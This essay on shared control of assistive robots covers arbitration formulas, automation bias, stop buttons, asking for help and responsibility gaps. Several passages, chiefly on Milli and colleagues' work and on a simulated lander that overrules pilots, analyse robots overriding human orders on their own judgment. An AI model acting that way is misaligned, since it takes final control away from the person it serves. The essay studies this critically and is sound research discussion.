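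Suppose a robot arm always obeys its operator's override. The operator notices 60% of the arm's mistakes, knows what to do instead in 90% of those cases, and acts in time in 70% of the cases where she knows what to do. She then prevents 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 38%, of the mistakes, even though she may override the arm at any moment. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* also had full authority to correct their ship's course, but they did not notice in time that it was wrong.

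### When the formula outvotes the user

Whether the user can override the arm depends on its arbitration rule, which decides how much her command and the policy's decision each count. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many earlier kinds of assistance are versions of one formula, known as linear blending:

Motion = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the user's command, P is what the robot would do by itself, and α is the robot's share of the decision, from 0 to 1.

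Suppose the arm is moving towards the sugar bowl at 10 centimetres per second. The user wants the mug behind her, so she pulls the joystick all the way back, which commands a retreat at the same speed. If the policy's weight, α, is 0.7, the combined velocity is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4 centimetres per second. Her command slows the arm, but it keeps moving towards the sugar bowl.

Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction of what the user wants. One measure of confidence they suggest is how close the robot is to the predicted object:

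c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres and the designers simply set α equal to c, the same pull on the joystick has these effects:

| Distance from the sugar bowl | α | What the arm does while she pulls back |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.25 | Retreats at 5 cm per second |
| 20 cm | 0.50 | Stands still |
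| 10 cm | 0.75 | Advances at 5 cm per second |

She loses the ability to pull the arm back just as its mistake becomes obvious. A good prediction method would reduce the problem by revising its guess when she pulls away. Dragan and Srinivasa describe methods that consider the whole path of her commands instead of only the latest one. But until the guess changes, the formula works against her commands.

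The paper also proves that a user can always get the arm out of a standstill, unless the policy opposes every possible command with exactly the weight needed to cancel it. In the example, the arm stands still at 20 centimetres if she pulls straight back, but moves if she pushes sideways. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the arm will go where she wants. At 10 centimetres, the arm is still moving towards the sugar bowl.

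Designers could give a stronger guarantee by capping α. With a cap of 0.4 and equal top speeds, pulling fully back always makes the arm retreat at 2 centimetres per second or more. However, the cap also means the arm gives less help when its guess is right and her hand is shaking.

Averaging two sensible commands can also produce a bad one. If the user steers left of a teapot and the policy steers right, an equal blend steers into it. Trautman's *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) shows that linear blending is prone to statistical inconsistencies. It proposes a probabilistic method that avoids them and includes linear blending as a special case. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared control into estimating what the user intends, planning a movement and blending the two policies. A user can lose control at any of these points, so a better blending rule doesn't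 help much if the robot has misjudged which cup she wants.

How strongly people want the robot to help depends on the task. Dragan and Srinivasa compared "timid" assistance, which makes small corrections even when the robot is confident, with "aggressive" assistance, which makes large ones even when it is unsure. In their study of people directing a robot to grasp objects, aggressive help was preferable on hard tasks, while opinions were split on easier ones. Their longer paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that arbitration, or how the user's input and the robot's assistance are combined, should depend on the robot's confidence both in itself and in the user. That makes sense for performance, but it gives less control to users whom the system rates as unskilled.

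### The nearest acceptable action

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid averaging. Their robot rules out actions that it estimates to be too bad, then takes whichever remaining action is closest to the user's command. An action a is acceptable if

Q(a) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − τ) × [Q(best) − Q(worst)]

Q is the estimated future reward, as in Q-learning, and τ is the robot's tolerance for poor commands. (The paper writes α for τ, although a higher value gives the user more control, not less.)

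Suppose the wheelchair arm is bringing a cup to the user's mouth. Its network estimates the value of carrying on at 0.9, slowing down at 0.8, stopping at 0.5 and backing away at 0.1. She feels a cough coming and pulls the joystick back:

| Tolerance τ | Lowest acceptable value | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Carries on |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | Slows down |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | Stops |
| 1 | 0.10 | Backs away |

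With any tolerance below 1, the user can override the network in small disagreements but not in the largest ones. This limit helps when her hand slips, but it can be dangerous when she has information the network lacks. If she is about to cough, for example, the network gives a low value to the action she needs.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people who had to land a simulated spacecraft at a marked site that only they could see. They set the tolerance to 0.6 when a person was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise, and added a key for deliberately doing nothing. Every participant succeeded more often and crashed less often with the assistant than without it.

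The researchers then had four people land a real drone with its camera pointing at a particular object. This time the tolerance was 1 whenever someone pressed a key, so the person's command always overrode the assistant's. People tended to turn the camera towards the object first, then leave the keys alone while the assistant flew to the landing pad. The results were similar, though the researchers call such a small sample mainly anecdotal. The same method can give people complete or only partial authority, depending on the tolerance the designers choose.

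In both experiments, people with the assistant succeeded significantly more often than the assistant did alone, but they also crashed significantly more often. Xiao and colleagues, however, write in their review that the method reduced crashes compared with both unassisted people and autonomous control. Human input was still useful despite the higher crash rate, because the assistant alone didn't know where to go. In simulation, it crashed only 16% of the time but landed at the right place less than 3% of the time.

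How much a user can influence the robot also depends on which users its designers had in mind. One of Reddy and colleagues' simulated pilots never fired the main engine and only signalled the direction of the landing site. This pilot succeeded in 46% of landings with an assistant trained on it, but never with an assistant trained on a pilot with slow reactions. Similarly, a robot arm trained on people who hold the joystick steadily may hardly respond to a wheelchair user who signals with short taps.

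*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* instead limits how many times the robot may intervene, either with a strict cap or with a penalty for each intervention. This lets the user feel more in charge. But it counts all interventions equally, and a user who may not mind ten small corrections to the angle of her mug would mind a single refusal to move it away from her face.

### Should a robot ever disobey?

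Some systems are deliberately designed without a user override. One example, from the review by Xiao and colleagues, is Li and colleagues' simulated moon lander, which overrules commands that look unsafe. This may serve the pilot, who doesn't want to crash, but it leaves the pilot without the final say.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, calculated how much worse outcomes are when a person always has the final say. In their model, the person and the robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what it is. At each step, she orders an action and the robot decides whether to follow the order. She doesn't always order what is best for her. The probability of an order is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is how good the ordered action is and a larger β means more mistakes.

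The paper defines the robot's *autonomy advantage* as the average extra reward from the robot's choice compared with the reward from following the order:

Δ = E[ R(robot's action) − R(ordered action) ]

If the robot always obeys, Δ is zero. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that correctly infers the person's preferences from her orders does at least as well as an obedient one, and does better unless she always orders the best action.

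For example, suppose the right mug is worth 1 to the user, the wrong one is worth 0 and β is 0.5. She then orders the right mug about 88% of the time, perhaps because she sometimes hits the wrong button. An obedient arm therefore brings her the right mug equally often. If the arm has inferred that she always wants the blue mug, it can bring that mug every time, but only by ignoring about 12% of her orders.

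Now suppose that she makes no mistakes. On 12% of mornings her hand is sore, so she orders the white mug because it is lighter. The record of her orders looks the same. If the arm's model of her preferences includes colour but not weight, obeying her would be better than acting on the model, because the arm would treat her orders for the white mug as slips and bring the heavy blue one on the mornings when she can't lift it.

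In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot disobeyed too often, and could do worse than an obedient robot, when its model left out features that mattered to the person. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more and still had an advantage over an obedient robot. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a check in which the robot always obeys during a trial period of, say, ten orders. For each order, the robot tests whether, under its model, some set of preferences would have made that order the best choice. If the model often fails this test, it is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. The check would not catch the sore hand, though, because a preference for white mugs explains each order for the white mug when taken alone.

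The proofs cover a simplified situation in which the person's preferences don't change and no step affects the next. They also assume that the robot's disobedience in itself does her no harm. But Reddy and colleagues point out that people need to see the effects of their commands to steer well, so a robot that keeps ignoring them makes their commands worse. Some people also value having the final say even when they use it badly. The paper concludes that robots should decide when to obey in the long term, but should err on the side of obedience while their models of people are unreliable. Researchers are still studying how robots should refuse, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) offers a benchmark for ethical disobedience.

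Designers of the wheelchair arm can treat commands differently depending on what could go wrong. The arm could refuse to move faster near the user's face, even if she pushes the joystick all the way, but always obey a command to back away. This wouldn't work for every machine. A spacecraft just above the ground, for example, could crash if it obeyed a command to cut its engine.

### Noticing that something is wrong

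An override only helps an operator who realises that she needs it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation often leaves people with the jobs they do worst. Designers automate whatever they can and ask a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even a motivated person cannot monitor a display well for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. The operator's skills also fade without practice, yet the situations in which she has to take over are likely to be unusual and difficult.

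Robots become harder to supervise as they become more reliable. Rachman and colleagues pointed out that a robot that works 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day fails 100 times a day. Over an eight-hour shift, it moves about every three seconds and fails about every five minutes, often enough to keep a supervisor alert. Suppose she catches 90% of the failures and misses ten a day. If engineers raise the robot's reliability to 99.99%, it fails about once a day, and she has to find one bad movement among 10,000. Even if she now catches only 30% of failures, she misses fewer than one a day on average. The factory is much safer, although she catches a smaller share of the failures and so has less control over them.

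People also tend to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students performed a simulated flying task, some with an aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it, who had to watch the instruments themselves. Many students also followed the aid's wrong advice even though correct instruments contradicted it.

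The students were not professional pilots, and the wheelchair user has a stronger motive to pay attention because spilled tea would burn her face. But if she has to watch every movement the arm makes while fetching things, she isn't free to talk to a visitor, and that freedom may be why she wanted help.

### Acting in time

Even a user who notices a mistake immediately needs time to react, and the arm keeps moving while she does. If it moves at speed v, the distance it covers before it stops is

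Distance = v × (time to notice + time to press stop + machine delay) + v²/(2a)

where a is how sharply it brakes. Suppose the user needs 0.7 seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do, the machine takes 0.1 seconds to respond, and it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Someone with a finger already on the button might need another 0.3 seconds to press it. Someone with a weak hand might need 2 seconds.

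| | Arm moving at 25 cm per second | Arm moving at 5 cm per second |
|---|---|---|
| Finger on the button | 31 cm | 6 cm |
| Weak hand | 73 cm | 14 cm |

If the arm goes wrong 20 centimetres from her face, either user can stop it at the lower speed, but neither can at the higher speed. Limiting the arm to 5 centimetres per second within 20 centimetres of the face therefore gives a user more control than a bigger stop button would, though her drinks arrive more slowly.

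Taking over is harder than stopping, because the user also has to work out what the arm is doing and what it should do instead. Bainbridge noted that operators of industrial plants need time to understand the state of the process before they can make good decisions about it. A user who has been chatting while the arm fetches her tea lacks that understanding of what the arm is doing, so her first correction may well push the cup in the wrong direction.

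Even a timely correction from her may fail if the arbitration rule gives the policy enough weight to keep the cup on its course.

### Robots that ask for help

One answer to these problems is for the robot to ask for help when it needs it, so that people needn't watch it constantly. The user could then attend to the arm for a few seconds while it is standing still. This requires the robot to detect when it is likely to be wrong.

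*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced a method called KnowNo for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes several possible next steps and gives each a probability. These probabilities can't be taken at face value, so KnowNo adjusts for their errors with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works from past cases. For the wheelchair arm, it would go like this:

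1. The manufacturer collects scenes in which it knows which cup the user meant, and records the probability that the model gave to the right cup in each.
2. It chooses how often the method may miss the right cup, say 10% of the time.
3. It sets a cutoff that enough of the right cups reach. With n scenes and a permitted error rate of ε, that means at least (n + 1)(1 − ε) of them, rounded up. With 19 scenes and an error rate of 10%, it is 18 of the 19.
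4. In a new scene, the arm keeps every cup whose probability reaches the cutoff. If exactly one cup is left, it fetches that cup. Otherwise, it asks.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.30. If the model gives the blue mug 0.85, the arm fetches it. If it gives the blue mug 0.55 and the white one 0.35, both exceed the cutoff, so the arm asks which one she wants. The method mathematically guarantees that the right cup is among those above the cutoff at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. With a less accurate model, the arm asks more often. In simulation and on real robots, KnowNo met the chosen success rates with 10 to 24% less human help than methods without such a guarantee.

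The guarantee holds only if new scenes resemble the recorded ones, so scenes from a showroom wouldn't do for a dark kitchen. It is also an average, so if a fifth of her fetches take place at night, the arm could keep the right cup every time by day and only half the time at night, and still reach 90% overall. According to the paper, the person must also give correct help when asked, and the calibration doesn't yet cover errors in seeing the scene or carrying out the movement, such as dropping the cup.

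Failure detectors address mistakes while the robot is moving. *SAFE* (2025) presents one for vision-language-action models, which often fail at tasks they weren't trained on. The detector reads the model's internal activity while the robot works and outputs a single number for how likely the task is to fail. Its developers trained it on recordings of successful and failed attempts, then tested it with three models on tasks new to the detector. It achieved the best trade-off between accuracy and speed among the methods they compared. A detector like this has to give a warning early enough for the robot to stop, go back or ask for help, but it doesn't have to explain why the robot is failing.

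A detector can still leave the user worse off if it makes her stop watching. Suppose the arm would spill 100 of 1,000 drinks, and she catches half of these failures when she watches, so 50 drinks spill. If she relies on a detector instead, 20 spill if it catches 80% of the failures, but 60 spill if it catches only 40%. The detector has to catch more failures than she did unless she keeps watching too, and automation bias suggests that she won't watch as carefully.

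False alarms matter too. If the better detector gives a warning in 10% of the 900 fetches that would have gone well, it produces 90 false alarms and 80 correct ones. She would soon learn that more than half of the warnings are wrong. The manufacturer can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more spills.

*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* goes further and uses a separate learned component to determine when control switches between the person and the robot. It argues that earlier methods for training robots with human intervention rely too heavily on people stepping in at the right moment. The design is a reasonable response to the evidence about monitoring, but a person who can steer only when the component allows it does not have ultimate control. The wheelchair arm could use such a component to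 prompt the user for help, as long as she can also take over whenever she wants.

### One scale or two

Researchers have traditionally described the division of labour between people and machines with a single scale. The best-known version comes from a 1978 report on underwater robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. In its widely used form, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

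In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers developed a ten-point scale of robot autonomy, from teleoperation to full autonomy. They ask what a robot *should* do as well as what it can do, and list considerations for choosing a level, such as how critical the task is and how reliable the robot is. The version they published in 2014 distinguishes between shared control where the person monitors the robot and steps in when she sees a problem, and shared control where the robot asks for help when it has difficulty. The evidence on monitoring suggests that this difference matters more than how many of the movements the robot makes.

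On such scales, more automation generally means less human control. Beer and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can operate without external control, so the trade-off is partly built into the definition. In 2020, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that designers should instead treat human control and computer automation as two separate dimensions. A bicycle gives its rider a high degree of control with little automation. An airbag is highly automated and allows little human control, since nobody could decide in time whether to inflate it. A phone camera has a lot of both, because the software sets the focus and exposure while the user chooses the picture, sees the result on the screen and can retake it.

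Shneiderman is right that a machine can take over much of the work without taking over the decisions a person cares about. A wheelchair arm that turns its own wrist while the user chooses the cup, the speed and when to drink gives her more control over her tea than a joystick that takes ten minutes to operate. But the user and the machine can still conflict over a single decision. If the user wants the cup to back away and the arm's policy would continue, only one of them can determine what the arm does. A designer who aims for both high control and high automation, as in Shneiderman's diagram, still has to write an arbitration rule that decides which one prevails.

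The camera is also an unusually easy case, because a bad photograph does no harm and the user can retake it, whereas spilled tea can't be undone. High automation and high control fit together best when the person can see what will happen beforehand or reverse it afterwards. A robot arm could get closer to this by showing which cup it is about to take and pausing briefly before it grasps.

### What happens after the stop button

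People usually regard a stop button as the clearest proof that a human has the final say. Standards for industrial robots treat stopping as more complicated than that. ISO 10218:2025 requires both an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which safety equipment triggers, for example when a sensor detects someone too close to the robot. Engineers also distinguish three ways of stopping:

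| Stop category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors is cut immediately |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep power to hold it still |

Cutting power to a factory arm bolted to the floor is usually safe, because brakes lock the joints. But the arm may have already trapped somebody against a table, so people also need a way to move it without motor power.

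The wheelchair arm falls outside this standard, and stopping it is more complicated. If the user presses stop while the arm is tilting a cup to her lips, the cup stays tilted and the drink keeps pouring. If the gripper opens when it loses power, the cup falls into her lap. The safe response is to turn the cup upright, move it slowly away and then stop. However, that relies on the software and motors working properly, and she may have pressed the button because they weren't. A sensible design might have one button that makes the arm back away and another, working independently of the policy, that cuts power to the gripper. The gripper would need to stay closed without power.

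This problem is worse for legged robots, because they need their motors to stay upright. If a 1.7-metre humanoid loses power and falls like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 25 kilometres per hour. A real robot's joints would probably fold and slow the fall, but anyone standing next to it could still be badly hurt. Pressing the emergency stop to protect a child might make the robot fall on the child.

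In 2025, ISO experts began drafting a separate safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. A study group at the IEEE, an engineering association, also named stability as one of the main gaps in standards for humanoids. A robot might crouch or sit down before it cuts power, but this takes time and needs a working balance controller. Until a manufacturer has shown that its robot can do this reliably, keeping people out of the area where it could fall protects them better than a stop button does.

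### When the human in control is somewhere else

Even when humans keep ultimate control of a robot, they may not be the people who use it. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. If NEO hasn't learned a chore, its owner can schedule a session in which a company employee steers it remotely while looking through its cameras. 1X says owners can mark areas as off limits and have people blurred in the image.

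Remote staff can handle situations that a learned policy can't, and their sessions can provide demonstrations for training it. But they may be less able than the user to meet the conditions for control. They see only what the cameras show, with a slight delay, and don't know, for example, that the user's hand is sore that morning. With a delay of 0.3 seconds between robot and operator, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels another 7.5 centimetres before the operator can begin to react.

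Remote help also becomes harder to get when one person looks after many robots. Suppose an employee looks after 20 robots that each need two minutes of help an hour. She is busy for 40 minutes of every hour, so if requests come at random, a robot that needs help will have to wait about two-thirds of the time. With 30 robots, she would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing. A robot that relies on remote help therefore needs something safe to do while it waits, such as putting the cup down.

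The user and the remote operator may also disagree. If the operator is guiding a mug towards the user's mouth and she wants it to stop, her command should override the operator's, because she can feel how hot the tea is. Her stop control therefore has to run on the robot itself, not through the company's servers, so that it still works when the connection fails.

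## Who is accountable for what the human and robot do

Xiao and colleagues begin their review by placing responsibility for an AI system's behaviour on the humans who "design, develop, and deploy" it, since a machine has no intentions and cannot answer for itself. But they also write that people in shared autonomy retain accountability as well as control. If a wheelchair-mounted robot arm spills hot tea on its user, the second claim suggests that she is accountable because she could have stopped it. Yet she didn't design or develop the arm, and if a care home bought it for her, she didn't deploy it either.

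### One spill, four questions

Suppose the user lives in such a care home. The manufacturer of her robot arm has found in tests that it often crushes thin plastic beakers, and has emailed every customer a warning not to use the beakers for hot drinks until an update is ready. The care home's manager never opens the email, and a carer unaware of the problem pours tea into a beaker. The user pushes the joystick towards it, the learned policy mistakes the beaker for a mug and closes the fingers too hard, and the tea scalds her leg.

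*Causal responsibility* concerns what contributed to the outcome, whether or not it involved wrongdoing. The user's push, the carer's choice of cup and the policy's grip all contributed, because without any one of them the tea would have stayed in the beaker.

Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. The user and the carer acted sensibly given what they knew. The manager had the warning and enough time to read it, so most of the blame is his.

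*Accountability* is the duty to answer for what happened and bear the consequences. Here it falls on the care home, which took on her care. The home has to explain the accident to her and prevent another one, even if the manager has since left.

*Legal liability* is an obligation that a court can enforce. In many countries, the manufacturer of a defective product must compensate people it injures, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. If a court decides that the arm was defective despite the emailed warning, the manufacturer must pay, even though it behaved better than the manager did.

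The user therefore "retains accountability" for this accident only in the weak sense that her push was one of its causes.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

This accident is easy to judge because the manager made a mistake. Suppose instead that the manufacturer had tested hundreds of soft cups without a failure, and the arm crushed this one because low sunlight fell on it in a way nobody had thought to test. The tea would still have scalded her, but nobody would have ignored a warning or been careless.

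Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that machines which learn will make such cases increasingly common. With ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the responsibility is the manufacturer's. No manual can say exactly what a learning machine will do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

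1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. Nobody can predict or control the particular actions of a machine that learns as it operates.
3. So when such an action causes harm, nobody is to blame.

In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer never programmed it to gallop. Better engineering can't remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias also thinks society won't give up these machines, since simpler ones can't do the same jobs. People must then either blame someone unfairly or accept harms for which nobody is to blame. He calls the second possibility the responsibility gap.

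Premise 1 may demand too much. *Find the Gap* (2024) points out that people often lack full knowledge or control of what they do, and we still hold them responsible. A tired carer who forgets to check the temperature of the tea did not choose to forget, but most people would blame her at least a little. The paper defends holding people responsible in such cases, arguing that it helps them become more responsible. However, Matthias requires control only "in a suitable sense", and the engineers had no more reason than anyone else to think of that particular sunlight. Blaming them might make them test more widely, but that would be a reason to blame them whether or not they deserved it.

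People can also be accountable because of control they had earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a driver who is too drunk to avoid a crash. We blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a manufacturer that can't control the arm's grip at the moment of the accident can be accountable because it chose to sell the arm for use with hot drinks.

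Premise 2 is convincing for single actions but much less so for kinds of action. Engineers can predict that the arm will crush some beakers, and estimate how many, even if they can't predict that it will crush a particular beaker next Tuesday. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. But a dairy that sells a thousand bottles of milk knowing that one is contaminated can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which one. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is arguably the main one for the wheelchair arm.

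The premise is also about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. A manufacturer can freeze the policy, test the frozen version and add limits that work outside the network. These precautions reduce the number of accidents like the one in low sunlight but do not eliminate them.

### Whether a gap is a problem

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no such gap exists. As John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), there is no gap if we can trace responsibility to a human. If we can't, and machines are not fit to be blamed, then nobody is a proper target for blame. The demand to hold someone responsible is then mistaken, so there is still no gap.

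Tigard is right that a harm doesn't prove somebody deserves blame. Matthias accepts this for ordinary accidents. If a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. The rover accident injures nobody, but the wheelchair user has a burned leg. She has reason to want an explanation, compensation and a safer arm even if nobody did anything wrong, and Tigard's argument doesn't show that she will get them. His later paper, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, comes closer to addressing her needs because it considers how people can demand answers from technological systems.

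*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps, because when every option is terrible, leaving the choice to a machine may spare a person the burden of having made it. This argument is hard to apply to the wheelchair arm, since choosing how hard to hold a beaker did not involve terrible options.

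Much of this dispute is about blame alone. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, use a classification with four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example with the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The accident in low sunlight |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the system's behaviour to those affected | The care home can't tell her why the arm squeezed |
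| Public accountability | An official who can explain it to the public | An inspector approved the arm but can't say on what grounds |
| Active responsibility | People able to meet their duty to prevent harm | Nobody knows whose job it is to read the manufacturer's warnings |

Tigard's argument works best against the first of these. The others can exist whether or not anyone deserves blame, and designers can address them. A record of what the arm sensed would help explain the accident, even though the learned policy is partly opaque. Giving a named person the job of reading the warnings could prevent another accident.

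### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and governments first demanded "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. They wanted more than a human "in the loop", because that phrase also covers an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* reports that critics consider having a human in the loop too loose a standard, because operators have limited time and information and are prone to automation bias. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two necessary conditions for meaningful control and apply them to both weapons and self-driving cars.

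The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, which means it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. One of their examples is a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. The program did well on its test photographs, but it was tracking the snow instead of the animals.

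A team can test tracking in the wheelchair arm by changing one fact at a time. These results are for an imagined arm that blends the user's commands with those of its policy and has no temperature sensor:

| Change | What her safety requires | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| The tea is hot instead of cold | Move more slowly near her face | Moves at the same speed |
| She pulls back just before the cup reaches her | Back away | Keeps advancing, because the policy outweighs her |
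| The beaker is soft | Grip gently or decline | Usually grips gently, but not in low sunlight |
| A child's hand is in the way | Stop | Stops |

This arm tracks the reason to avoid hitting people but not the reason to avoid burning them. A better policy could fix this, but so could a change to the arm's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that separate lanes could keep a self-driving car under control if it can't deal safely with cyclists. Likewise, the care home could throw away its plastic beakers.

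The reasons could be those of a designer or a legislator rather than the user, so a robotic arm that won't speed up near the user's face, even when she directs it to with the joystick, could still be under meaningful human control. Such control doesn't make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty.

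The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This case fails the tracing condition because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

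The same thing could easily happen with the arm. An engineer who knows about the soft cups assumes the care home checks which cups it uses, while the carer, who knows she is responsible for the drinks, assumes the arm can hold any cup. To pass the test, the manufacturer could train one care home employee using the arm's actual failure rates, and the home could give that person the authority to take the arm out of service. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A practice session with empty cups would be one such check.

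These conditions help assign responsibility, but they don't establish the "ultimate control" that Xiao and colleagues attribute to the person in shared autonomy. If the trained member of staff were asleep at home when the arm went wrong, the arm would still pass the tracing test, but the user couldn't stop it unless its designers had also given her a working override.

### Attempts to measure responsibility

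Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a scoring table for tracing, which Calvert and others developed for automated vehicles. It rates everyone involved from 0 to 5 on four things: operating the system, being involved in its use, understanding it, and understanding their own moral responsibility for it. The table takes the highest score anyone gets on each, and the lowest of those four becomes the final score, so a weakness in any one limits the result. In a worked example with a vehicle that either a person or a computer could drive, operation scored 5 and involvement 4, but both kinds of understanding scored 2, so the final score was 2.

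Here is the method applied to the wheelchair arm, with invented scores from 0 to 5:

| | User | Carer | Engineer | Highest | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates the arm | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Is involved in its use | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Understands the arm | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Understands their responsibility | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The arm gets 4 out of 5, but this score combines the engineer's understanding of the arm with the carer's sense of responsibility, a split that tracing should rule out. Nobody scores more than 2 on both. A team could correct this by taking the lower of each person's two scores for understanding and using the highest result, which gives the arm a 2. The scores would still be subjective ratings, as Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge.

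Researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review, found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential to such control. Tracing appeared in 17 of the works it analysed and tracking in 12. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, says a general method has been missing and proposes a framework for any autonomous system. The framework includes people at different distances from the machine, from its user to designers and regulators. This makes it harder to overlook people such as managers, though a team still has to decide how much control each person ought to have.

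Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, use probabilities instead of ratings. They define the blameworthiness of choosing one arrangement, a, over another, a′, as the increase in the chance of a bad outcome:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′)}

If the arm spills 10% of drinks with the policy's help and 4% when the user steers by hand, the decision to provide the help scores 0.06. The model then multiplies this score by a discount factor for any savings in cost or effort, so a factor of 0.5 reduces it to 0.03.

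For a single error, the model compares what happened with what would have happened if the person had made the decision alone:

| Would the person alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking |
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed its rule for asking |

The middle row is surprising because asking for help would not have changed the outcome. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin justify it by holding the AI to the standard of a responsible system, which should ask for help if a person might be able to give it.

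The researchers tested the model on chest X-rays. A weak neural network looked for pneumonia and passed uncertain cases to a stronger network, which stood in for the doctor. Of the 158 errors they classified, the "doctor" was responsible for only 2. The weak network had failed to pass on the other 156 cases, 73 of which the stronger network would have got right.

The model is valuable because it directs attention to the rule for asking for help, which a company designs and can improve. It also doesn't make the human responsible by default for whatever the AI does. But in practice someone else has to take on half of the responsibility it assigns to "the AI", since software can't explain itself to an injured person or pay her. The test involved no real doctors, who might have followed the network's wrong suggestions. And the model doesn't cover sequences of decisions, which Qi, Schölkopf and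 Jin leave for future work. When the arm and its user adjust to each other many times a second, it is hard to say what the user would have done alone.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

A crumple zone is the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the idea to describe how a person can take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

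Shared control could easily put a wheelchair user in this position. In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, people who shared control with the robot didn't blame the algorithm even for errors it caused. If the user spills her tea while she and the policy are both steering, she and the people around her may assume that her hand slipped.

The best-documented cases involve cars, because a death on a public road can lead to an official investigation and a trial, both of which draw on recorded data, while a spill in somebody's kitchen usually leaves no public record. Like the arm, the cars had a human supervisor who could override the automation, but they moved faster, and the victims were bystanders rather than the people at the controls.

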